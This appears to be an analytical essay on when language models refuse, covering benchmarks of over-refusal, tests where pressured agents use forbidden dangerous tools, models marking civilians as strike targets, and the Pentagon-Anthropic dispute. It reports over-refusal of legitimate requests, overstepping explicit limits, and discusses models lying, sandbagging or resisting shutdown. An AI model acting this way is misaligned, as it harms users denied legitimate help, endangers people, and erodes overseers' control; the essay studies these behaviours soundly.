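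The researchers had a model write 1,290 such requests, including control cases in which the rule was fair and properly applied. Automated checks rejected cases where a reasonable person might defend an allegedly unjust rule, or where the user's method gave the model a separate reason to refuse. The researchers then sent the requests to 18 versions of models from seven families, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Grok 4. A response counted as help only if the user could act on it, so sympathy or a suggestion to consult a lawyer counted as a refusal. By this standard, the models refused 75.4% of the requests to get round defective rules.

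If we count helping someone evade a fair rule as wrongful and helping someone evade a defective rule as legitimate, we can calculate d′ from the published percentages.

| | Helped evade fair rules | Helped evade defective rules | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 versions | 4.2% | 24.6% | 1.04 |
| All versions, requests needing no dangerous knowledge | 7.1% | 40.4% | 1.23 |
| Grok 4 | 33.5% | 58.0% | 0.63 |

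The models distinguished between the two kinds of rule, but not well. They did this slightly better when helping required no dangerous knowledge, such as how to commit fraud, but they still refused about 60% of requests involving defective rules.

The models often considered what was wrong with a rule before refusing to help. They discussed whether a defect undermined the rule in 57.5% of responses about defective rules, compared with 4.5% for fair rules. Discussing the defect made little difference to whether they helped. The published figures imply that they helped in about 26% of cases when they discussed it and about 23% when they did not.

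Pattison and colleagues conclude that the models' capacity for moral reasoning has little influence on their refusals. That may be too strong, because a model that considered a rule's defect but decided the rule should stand would also count as having discussed the defect. The GPT-5.4 judge that classified the responses also found such discussion more often than human reviewers did. It flagged about 70% of the unhelpful responses as citing a separate harm, such as legal risk to the user. Pattison and colleagues suspect this figure is too high, but some of these refusals probably did reflect a judgement about the consequences.

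A model also has only the user's account. It can't check whether a landlord's rule is as unfair as the tenant claims, so a developer might reasonably prefer it to suggest filing a complaint or consulting a lawyer. Still, a model that refuses whenever a request involves breaking a rule isn't showing moral restraint, because, like a reflexively compliant model, it responds without judging whether helping would be wrong.

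Making models more willing to help would not by itself correct this. Grok 4 helped users evade defective rules at more than twice the average rate, but it also helped a third of the users who wanted to evade fair ones. Its d′ was lower than for the models as a group, so it was not more willing to help because it better judged which rules deserve obedience.

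## Speed, deliberation and restraint

Speed is central to Kilner's account of the bypass, because his soldiers fire before they have time to judge. For a language model, speed can mean three things. A developer or user can shorten or switch off the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Training can reward the model for finishing in fewer words or steps. Someone can give the model a deadline during a task. A deadline usually doesn't reduce how long the model can reason, so it acts more as an argument for cutting corners than as a shortage of time.

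### Answering without reasoning

Skipping the reasoning should weaken restraint if a model needs several steps to identify a request as harmful, but it should matter little if whether the model will refuse is in effect already determined by the time it has read the request.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, compared four fairly small open models with reasoning on and off. They gave the models thousands of harmful and harmless prompts, collected 32 answers to each prompt in each mode, and checked whether most of the answers were refusals. Depending on the model and the type of prompt, 70–97% of prompts had the same outcome in both modes. Where reasoning changed the outcome, it tended to make OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refuse more and the other three comply more. No model became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so reasoning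 seems to have changed how readily the models refused more than it improved their ability to tell the two kinds of request apart.

Whether a model would refuse or comply was often predictable from the start of its reasoning. A simple classifier reading the model's activations at the first reasoning token distinguished eventual refusals from eventual compliance with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95. When the researchers cut the reasoning off after a fifth of its length and had the model answer eight times from that point, the eight answers nearly always agreed.

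A quick decision can still be a good one, and Ri and colleagues accept that some prompts are clear enough to settle immediately. Their better evidence that these models can deliberate but seldom do comes from points where the written reasoning switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. Only 15–34% of the reasoning samples contained such a switch. The researchers generated 100 answers from just before each switch and 100 from just after it, and found that 71–92% of the switches had no significant effect on the answer. The rest nearly always moved the answer in the direction the text implied.

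Other comparisons conflict on whether reasoning makes a model safer or riskier. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that reasoning made the smallest and largest of Alibaba's Qwen3 models riskier and the mid-sized ones safer. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025), reasoning raised the share of harmful answers in all three Qwen3 models tested, from 35.4% to 41.4% in the 8-billion-weight version, 32.3% to 35.6% in the 14-billion version and 30.9% to 41.5% in the 32-billion version. The two studies measured harm differently, which may explain some of the conflict.

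More reasoning can help a lot when a request does not state the harm openly. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* reports that gpt-oss-120b's share of safe answers in long documents rose from 12% at low reasoning effort to 63% at high effort.

### More reasoning, more false refusals

The military refusal benchmark shows why more refusals are not always better. FitzGerald and colleagues tested xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with and without reasoning on the veterans' queries and on two sets written by AI models.

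| Queries | Reasoning | Answered | Refused as unsafe | Said it lacked information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' set (221) | On | 16.6% | 83.3% | 0.0% |
| | Off | 58.1% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| AI variations on the veterans' set (1,500) | On | 42.7% | 57.0% | 0.1% |
| | Off | 72.5% | 27.4% | 0.0% |
| AI-written set on 62 military topics (1,047) | On | 11.4% | 75.2% | 12.4% |
| | Off | 13.9% | 84.3% | 1.5% |

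Grok refused twice as many of the veterans' queries with reasoning as without it. All of those queries were legitimate, so the additional refusals were false refusals and don't show greater moral restraint.

On the last set the order reversed, and Grok refused less with reasoning. But it also answered slightly fewer queries, and it said much more often that it lacked the information. Many questions in this set have no answer. One asks about the weaknesses of "the carrier's" electronic warfare equipment without saying which carrier. Refusals and replies that information was missing together total 87.6% with reasoning and 85.8% without. Reasoning mostly changed the reason Grok gave for not answering, and in many cases the new reason was probably correct.

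### Reasoning towards compliance

The Qwen3 results, by contrast, point to models reasoning themselves into complying. Yong and Bach had already found reasoning models inventing innocent explanations for harmful requests, and *When Models Outthink Their Safety* also suggests that explicit reasoning gives a model more chances to justify an unsafe answer. On this view, extra time to reason is a danger, much as an officer with an evening to consider an unlawful order might spend it looking for a justification.

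The comparisons with reasoning switched on and off are good evidence that reasoning can increase compliance, but weaker evidence that the excuses cause the increase. If the outcome is usually predictable from the first token, an excuse halfway through may only rationalise what the model was already going to do. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* also reports that, for some prompts, opening sentences with similar meanings led to entirely different outcomes, so the model's answer in those cases depended on the wording of its first sentence rather than on being persuaded by an argument.

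Differences in training may explain why reasoning makes some models more likely to refuse and others more likely to comply. OpenAI has trained some of its models to reason about its safety rules before they answer, which might be why gpt-oss-20b tends to refuse more. A model that learned to reason mainly on maths and code has had more practice at finding ways to finish a task.

### Rewards for finishing quickly

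Long reasoning is expensive, so some developers train models to keep it short. The simplest method subtracts a small penalty for every token. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) describes a test of this on maths problems with a small Llama model, using the reward

R = 1[correct] − 0.005 × (number of tokens)

where 1[correct] is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. After 50 training steps, the average solution had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, but accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. The reward formula favours this trade. Saving 49 tokens is worth about 0.245, while the lost accuracy costs only 0.183, so the average reward rises from roughly 0.15 to 0.21.

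A check for harm could disappear in the same way. On harmless training tasks, the check uses tokens without earning any reward, so a length penalty discourages it. The effect might also spread beyond those tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) found that models trained to shorten their reasoning in one subject, such as maths, wrote less on every other kind of task, and that the shortening carried over to agents using tools.

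Shortening a model's reasoning need not make the model worse at its task. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports a method that cut reasoning length by 64.3% on average while accuracy rose by 5.7%. The method puts most of the penalty on the steps that do least to make the correct answer more likely. This protects the steps that help solve a maths problem, but a check for harm contributes nothing to the answer, so the method could penalise that check more heavily than a flat penalty would.

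These results concern accuracy, and applying them to refusals is a guess. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (Balaji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured safety directly. The researchers started with models that had been trained only on maths and science problems to reason for a requested number of tokens. The smaller model, with 1.5 billion weights, did poorly on safety. The researchers then trained the models further, rewarding them separately for safe answers and for keeping to the requested length. Afterwards, the models' answers became safer as the requested length increased from 512 tokens to 3,600.

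The test used 60 harmful prompts and no harmless ones, so it can't show whether the models got better at telling the two apart. The models had also been rewarded for giving safe answers after reasoning, so longer reasoning might not help a model without that training.

Balaji and colleagues also tried to speed up the models by storing their weights less precisely. With 4-bit weights, the share of safe answers at 512 tokens fell from 40% to 10%. With 8-bit weights, the loss was small, and longer reasoning could make up for it. The small 8-bit model was about as safe after 2,048 tokens as the full-precision model was after 1,024, and took 19 seconds instead of 15. Speeding up a model therefore doesn't have to make it less safe, but developers can miss a loss of safety if they test only speed and accuracy.

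### Deadlines within a task

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of pressure on AI agents. Each of its 979 scenarios gives an agent a job and two tools that could finish it, one safe and one dangerous. The agent's instructions forbid the dangerous tool and describe the damage it would do. The safe tool always returns an error, which the agent learns is not its own fault. The agent then receives twelve increasingly urgent messages, from senders who rise in rank from automated systems to senior executives. In the version with time pressure, the deadline shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour.

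The researchers tested 12 models, and newer models have since overtaken all of them. The table gives the share of scenarios in which a model used the forbidden tool.

| Model | Before any pressure | By the end, under time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 12.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 81.8% |
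| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.4% |

Deadlines had a similar effect to the other five kinds of pressure, which included financial losses, threats to replace the agent and offers of more power. Those five produced averages between 42.8% and 49.0%, and the average for all six was 46.9%.

Some of the increase may not come from pressure. The first column covers one round, while the second counts any misuse in up to 13 rounds, during which the safe tool keeps failing. An agent with a constant 5% chance of misuse per round would have a 49% chance of misuse over 13 rounds, even if the messages had no effect. On average, about 23% of the misuse followed the first and mildest message, more than followed any later one. A comparison with twelve neutral messages would show how much the urgency adds.

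When the researchers asked whether the agents were allowed to use the dangerous tool, the models answered "no" in more than 99% of cases. This is close to what we would expect from a bypass, but knowing that a rule forbids something is different from judging it wrong. In explaining themselves, the agents most often said they needed the tool to finish the task, and some argued that the benefits outweighed the risks. If those explanations are honest, they fit a raised threshold better than a bypass.

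Many agents also seem to have relied on the tool's name. When the researchers gave the dangerous tool a harmless-sounding name but left the warnings in place, OpenAI's o4-mini used it in 59.3% of scenarios, up from 15.8%. The agents had time to read the warnings more carefully, and doing so would have helped.

Pressure can also build without anyone applying it. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) found that agents planning trips met fewer of their users' requirements when tasks became longer or tools less reliable. An agent that overspends a travel budget may just have lost track of it, so this is weak evidence of eroded restraint. *Agentic Pressure* (2026) tries to distinguish forgetting a rule from giving in to pressure by scoring what agents write. One level of its scale, "ambivalent bargaining", covers agents that acknowledge a rule and then look for an exception.

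### People under time pressure

Psychologists usually study hurried moral choices with dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making* summarises a theory that an emotional reaction against harming people comes quickly, while counting the lives saved takes longer. If the theory is right, people in a hurry should be more reluctant to kill, the opposite of what critics of reflexive training fear.

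The experiments don't bear this out consistently. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, the 543 people who answered under time pressure chose to sacrifice the few for the many in 48.6% of dilemmas, and the 559 who had to wait did so in 45.3%, a difference that was not significant. A smaller experiment, *Pulling the lever in a hurry*, also found no effect from an eight-second limit. But *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas* (Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura, 2022) found that the share of Japanese students willing to sacrifice someone fell from 52.9% for quick judgements to 43.7% after deliberation and 37.0% after a group discussion.

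Restraint is also hard to distinguish from inaction in these studies. In most dilemmas, saying "no" means both refusing to harm someone and doing nothing, and *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment* suggests that people short of time may simply say "no" to hard cases. They would then resemble a model that refuses every request. *Anticipatory Stress Increases Deontological Inclinations* describes an earlier study that measured the two tendencies separately and found that stress made people more sensitive to moral rules. But stress differs from time pressure, and participants in trolley dilemmas are not following orders.

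Mistaken shots are a better parallel for reflexive firing. When participants in *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* had 850 milliseconds to respond, they took longer to hold fire correctly than to shoot correctly. A tighter limit is therefore likely to increase mistaken shots at unarmed people more than failures to shoot armed ones. Waiting can also endanger the officer. In an experiment cited in *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, a suspect with a lowered gun needed about 360 milliseconds to raise it and fire, while an officer already aiming needed about 380 to shoot back.

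Taylor (2021), in *"Engineering Resilience" Into Split-Second Shoot/No Shoot Decisions*, looked for a way to give officers more time to decide with little drawback. He randomly assigned 313 American police officers to start with a training pistol aimed, held at chest height or held at the navel. A man on a screen then pulled out either a gun or a phone. Remsberg reports in *Study: Muzzle position can have major impact on shooting decisions* that nearly two-thirds of officers who were already aiming shot the man with the phone, compared with 30% of those holding the pistol low. The low position added only 0.11 seconds to the average response, and all the officers shot the man with the gun, regardless of starting position.

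The officers with lowered pistols were therefore better at telling the two cases apart, not just slower to shoot. The extra time may not be the only reason, since Taylor also suggests that an officer's own arms and gun can block the view of the suspect's hands. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of eye-tracking studies, supports the idea that what officers look at matters. It found that accurate decisions were associated with efficient use of attention, and that in one study elite officers increasingly fixed their gaze on the object in the suspect's hand.

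More training doesn't always go with better judgement. *A Reasonable Officer* describes a realistic scenario in which 14 of about 122 participants wrongly shot a man who was threatening to harm himself with a knife. The odds of this mistake were 37% higher for each step up in training and 12% higher for each year of service. With so few shootings and no random assignment, these figures can't show that training caused the mistakes. They are consistent with the possibility that some training makes officers quicker to treat a knife as a threat without making them better at recognising when the person holding it is a danger only to himself.

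### Time or training

Giving an agent more time did not reliably improve discrimination in the models that Ri and colleagues tested, or consistently do so in people facing moral dilemmas, which suggests that time is not the decisive factor. Extra time helped when there was something worth noticing and the agent was looking for it, as when an officer had a moment longer to see the phone.

A reminder to consider safety can direct a model's attention without retraining it. Ri and colleagues tested a method that places a short reminder at the start of a model's reasoning. We can calculate d′ with and without the reminder from their percentages.

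| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.1% → 31.8% | 6.0% → 13.5% | 0.43 → 0.63 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 29.4% → 69.3% | 21.2% → 49.1% | 0.26 → 0.53 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 52.7% → 68.1% | 38.5% → 71.9% | 0.36 → −0.11 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.5% → 77.5% | 44.9% → 48.8% | 0.76 → 0.79 |

All the values of d′ are low, partly because the researchers chose difficult harmful prompts. The reminder to think about safety made every model refuse more of both harmful and harmless requests. It also improved discrimination in Qwen and Olmo, a somewhat better result than Ri and colleagues' emphasis on false refusals suggests. But it removed what little discrimination Phi had shown, so such a reminder is evidently not enough to make a model think about safety well.

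*ThinkSafe* (2026) offers more direct evidence about training. It trained Qwen3 models on examples of refusals and helpful answers, then repeated the training with the reasoning removed from the refusals only. The models trained without that reasoning gave more harmful answers. The 4-billion-parameter version's average score on general reasoning also fell from 77.2% to 57.8%, so the damage extended beyond moral judgement. Both sets of models had the same opportunity to think before answering, but they had learned to use it differently.

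How an agent has learned to use its time therefore seems to matter more than how much time it has, as long as it has enough to notice what is wrong. A soldier ordered to shoot prisoners usually has enough. But if his training has taught him to think only about how to carry out an order, a few more seconds are unlikely to make him ask whether he should.

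## The dispute over military models that rarely refuse

The Pentagon has sought a version of OpenAI's language model technology with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes the contract document containing this request, which the news site The Intercept obtained by suing for government records. A few months before the document became public, the Pentagon had broken with Anthropic over limits on how it could use Claude.

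### The contract document

In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that each was worth up to $200 million and covered prototype tools for uses from logistics to "warfighting". The phrase about refusals appears in P00003, an updated version of OpenAI's contract.

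OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the phrase is in the contract they signed. An OpenAI spokesman told Biddle that the document looked like an earlier draft, that OpenAI had rejected the language, and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it.

Some details suggest that the version with the phrase was the signed one. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. On 6 February 2026 both sides signed a separate document indicating that OpenAI agreed to an expanded version P00003. A government lawyer at first confirmed that the version with the phrase had been signed. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

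The signed text would settle the matter, but the Pentagon has not produced it. By OpenAI's own account, the Pentagon proposed the phrase, so the document is good evidence that the military wanted this but weak evidence that OpenAI agreed to build it. The document's heavy redactions also make it hard to tell whether "refusal" meant any refusal or only refusals of legitimate requests.

Suppose a developer promises that its model will refuse no more than 0.5% of legitimate requests. If the model has a d′ of 2.12, it will then refuse only about 32% of wrongful ones. To keep refusing 90% of wrongful requests, it would need a d′ of about 3.86. Raising the threshold for refusal would be far easier than improving the model's ability to tell the two kinds of request apart by that much, and either would satisfy the phrase in the document.

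### The break with Anthropic

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about which uses a contract should forbid, not about how often Claude refuses. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024 and got a dedicated version, Claude Gov, in March 2025. Anthropic let them use it for offensive cyber operations and to analyse foreign intelligence, but its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target and launch a strike on its own. The court calls these terms "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the Pentagon used the model.

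In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every limit and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said he would declare the company a supply chain risk if it refused, a label meant for suppliers who might compromise the military's systems. He also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits, which would have treated the company as essential to national security instead of a threat to it. Amodei publicly refused two days later. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies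 to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

### The legal position

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company has won its case on one and lost on the other. The older law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. On 27 August 2026 the California court set aside the designation under that law and ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

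The newer law, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld Anthropic's exclusion under this law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority gave weight to both the contract and Claude's refusals. It noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped the model from performing tasks for government users more than once.

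In the California case, the government repeatedly cited one such incident in its briefs, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. According to the court, Anthropic worked promptly with the agency to fix this, and nothing suggested that the agency was unhappy with the result. These were false refusals by a model that Anthropic had not adapted to the work, so they are weak evidence of how Claude Gov would behave in a war.

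The appeals court's reasoning does not depend on that incident. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had argued that it has no remote "kill switch", but the majority answered that the Pentagon will need new versions of Claude, and that Anthropic shapes each one through training. On this reading, training a model to refuse could count as a supply chain risk even if the developer means well and is open about it. Judge Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered deceptive and subversive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

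The two courts also disagree about the Pentagon's motives. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the appeals court's timeline, in which the Pentagon tolerated Anthropic's public advocacy throughout 2024 and 2025 and acted only when the contract talks failed.

The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since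 2018. Neither court has had to decide whether a military model should refuse anything.

### How often models refuse soldiers' questions

Solid evidence supports the complaint that models refuse too much. In March 2026, FitzGerald and colleagues at EdgeRunner AI published the benchmark on which Grok refused twice as many queries with reasoning as without. Veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote its 221 queries, choosing realistic, common questions. The researchers tested 31 public models on them.

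A program searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't". If it found one, a second model classified the reply as a refusal, a deflection (a vague answer or a change of subject) or an admission that the tested model lacked the information. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
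| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 2.1% |
| MiniMax M2 | 8.7% | 69.7% | 21.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

OpenAI's six models refused between 87.3% and 97.3% of the queries, which would give the Pentagon a reason to raise refusals with OpenAI. The two Claude models refused far fewer. Even if deflections and blank replies count as failures, the Claude models answered 39% to 47% of the queries, while OpenAI's models answered at most 12.5%. Anthropic, the company the Pentagon excluded, therefore made the more compliant models, at least on this test. However, the test used public models rather than the versions either company supplied to the military, and newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

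The percentages don't measure how often models refuse soldiers in everyday use, because the veterans picked questions that models were likely to refuse. The scoring may also miss some deflections, since a vague reply without a phrase like "I can't" counted as an answer. FitzGerald and colleagues checked their judge model against two other models and found over 98% agreement, but they had no human verdicts to compare it with. Even with these limitations, a model that refused 95% of the questions probably refuses too often.

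Cutting refusals in one of EdgeRunner's own military models cost little performance on other tasks at first, and much more as refusals approached zero.

Since every query is legitimate, the benchmark measures only false refusals and cannot show whether a model would refuse a wrongful order. Two models that each refuse 2% of the veterans' queries would get the same score, even if one refused 90% of requests to help kill prisoners and the other refused only 2%. To tell them apart, researchers would need a set of wrongful requests, worded like the legitimate ones and written by people who know the law of war.

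### Whether models will pick out targets

Models that refuse to discuss terrorist tactics mostly did not refuse to choose people for an attack in the tests described in Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026). The company, which evaluates AI models, tested 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

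In one exercise, Vals AI built a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, civilians, journalists, medics and ambulances, and had models mark targets in drone images. In another, models reported whether they could see people in drone images. When they reported people, a strike followed, and the models then saw the aftermath. The third exercise used real satellite images of Minab, Iran, where a school stands next to a military complex. The United States bombed the school in February 2026 and killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children.

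The models seldom refused, and no separate filter blocked a request. They often marked civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated, and many marked the school. Most continued after seeing casualties. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked through all 30 locations in the survey, even though it was shown images of the aftermath after 20 of its reports. Terrill (2026), in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*, reports that about half of the models identified targets immediately. Nearly all did so once the researchers had led them to think that nothing real was at stake.

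Some of this compliance is not a failure of moral restraint. An army at war may lawfully locate enemy soldiers, and a model that complies after being falsely told that nobody can be hurt is acting on wrong information. Marking an ambulance is more troubling. The model may have recognised the ambulance and marked it anyway, or it may have failed to recognise it. The school at Minab could also easily look like part of the complex from above.

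A few lines of the models' written reasoning suggest that they sometimes recognized the potential harm and went ahead anyway. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, noted people lying on the ground, reminded itself that it "must not overthink safety", and reported a human below. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noted casualties and decided that this was fine. That resembles a bypass, although two examples cannot show how common it is. Models typically refused when asked to make the decision to strike, so they seem to treat choosing targets quite differently from ordering an attack, even if one leads directly to the other.

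Vals AI did not measure how accurate the models' targeting was, whether it complied with the law of armed conflict, or how models would perform in the US military's own systems. Its results can't be combined with EdgeRunner's to calculate d′, because the two tests used different models and different kinds of request. Still, many models refuse most of the veterans' legitimate questions, while others, some newer versions from the same developers, help find people to attack. A likely explanation is that developers have trained models to refuse dangerous-sounding text and have paid much less attention to images and coordinates.

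### The case for compliance

FitzGerald and colleagues want closed military models to reach zero refusals. They argue that soldiers need accurate answers in dangerous situations, when a refusal could take time they do not have. War is also violent, and someone defending a base against terrorists has to understand how terrorists attack.

Their benchmark shows that models refuse questions they should answer, though not that a refusal has harmed anyone. It gives less support to the proposed remedy, a model that rarely refuses. The harm would come from false refusals, and a model that was better at telling legitimate requests from wrongful ones could avoid those without carrying out wrongful requests.

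A defender of zero refusals could reply that the model doesn't need to tell acceptable requests from unacceptable ones, because a soldier with a legal duty to disobey plainly criminal orders decides what to do with its answers. This argument works well if the model is used like a reference book. It is weaker in an arrangement like Vals AI's survey, in which a strike followed whenever the model reported a person. It fails if the model both selects the target and launches the strike, because no soldier is left to refuse. How much a military model should refuse therefore depends partly on how many people still have to act before its output hurts anyone.

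Hegseth's complaint about a veto raises the separate issue of who has the authority to decide. Americans can vote out a president but not the directors of an AI company. Amodei himself wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and he offered to help it move to another supplier. But Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with him, said that Anthropic had once proposed that the military call the company in real time to ask for exceptions to its two limits. If so, an executive might have had to decide during an operation whether it could go ahead. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

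The objection to a company's veto is strong against an arrangement like that, but weaker against refusals trained into a model. Once the Pentagon has installed a version of Claude, Anthropic cannot alter it or see what the military asks, so it has no say over a particular operation. Its influence comes earlier, when it decides what the model will refuse. A government that dislikes those decisions can buy a different model, if some developer offers one.

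The Pentagon's public demand was for all *lawful* uses, so it also leaves room for some refusals. A model that refused only plainly unlawful orders could meet that demand in full, but it might not meet a demand for minimal refusals of every kind. The two demands differ only over unlawful orders, where refusal matters most.

Another argument for compliance is that a model's values may be mistaken. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that, at the appeals court hearing, Judge Katsas worried about an unpredictable model that "might not work in ways the government wants". Pattison and colleagues found that models usually refuse to help people get round unjust rules, which supports the worry. The argument is also awkward for Amodei, because if Claude is too unreliable to choose whom to kill, as he holds, it may also be too unreliable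 to judge whether an officer's order is wrong.

Supporters of refusal can answer that a person can often do a wrongly refused task some other way, but nobody can undo a strike. This argument is sound for most planning and intelligence work. It is much weaker for a model that helps shoot down incoming missiles, because a refusal could lead to as many deaths as a wrongful strike.

Refusing a lawful order and carrying out a criminal one are both worse mistakes when many copies of the same model make them across a whole army. If one soldier in a company misjudges an order, the others may not, but copies of a model will tend to misjudge it together.

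### The case for refusal

Soldiers have sometimes stopped an abuse of power by refusing to take part. In August 1991, elite Soviet troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic argues that people who seize power illegitimately have usually needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials, and that AI could make that cooperation unnecessary. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to refuse to help with such attempts, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic itself.

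In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how AI could help a person or small group seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Someone at a developer could build a secret loyalty into systems that the military later adopts, or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself. The three authors recommend training models not to assist with coups and auditing them for hidden loyalties.

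Refusal by soldiers is a less reliable safeguard than the Soviet case suggests. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against protesters, but the Chinese army replaced him and other officers carried out the order. At My Lai, enough soldiers obeyed for the killing to go ahead. Still, even when only some soldiers refuse, they can slow an operation, force a leader to look for more willing officers, and warn other people that something is wrong. A leader with a force of fully obedient machines would face none of these obstacles.

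It is less certain whether machines that refuse would replace those obstacles. A general cannot retrain a reluctant regiment overnight, but whoever controls a model's weights may be able to remove its refusals quickly, as Qi and colleagues nearly did with ten examples. Trained refusals would therefore protect a country from a coup only if the plotters could not retrain the model, for example because several independent officials had to approve any change.

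In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to refuse to break a broad set of laws, even when the person in charge tells them to. They call agents that lack this restraint "AI henchmen". The proposal addresses much of Hegseth's objection, because legislatures and courts would set the limits instead of a company.

Having a model follow the law does not meet all of Anthropic's concerns. Amodei objected to some surveillance precisely because he thought it might be lawful, under laws written before anyone could analyse so much data about so many people. A model that mistakes the Minab school for a barracks could also apply the law of war correctly and still mark the school as a target. And someone who has seized power may be able to rewrite the laws that the model follows.

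### Declining a task and resisting oversight

Much of the fear of models that refuse is a fear that they will resist oversight, which is worse. When a model openly declines a task, the people in charge can do it themselves, use another model, or retrain or switch off the one that declined. A model that resists oversight tries to stop them. It might lie about what it has done, sabotage the work, do it badly on purpose, or try to avoid being shut down.

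Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to refuse as a conscientious objector but not to undermine appropriate human oversight. Claude should generally put this restriction above its other values, because training may have given it bad values that nobody has noticed. This partly answers the argument from mistaken values, since developers can see and correct a mistaken refusal if the model refuses openly. However, the constitution applies to Anthropic's general-access models, so it does not settle how a military version should behave.

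The same distinction divides the judges. Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, which would be sabotage. The California court found that Anthropic had no way to do this and that the Pentagon tests each version before using it. On the appeals court, Judge Henderson thought only deceptive or subversive acts should count as manipulation, but the majority thought openly imposed restrictions could count too.

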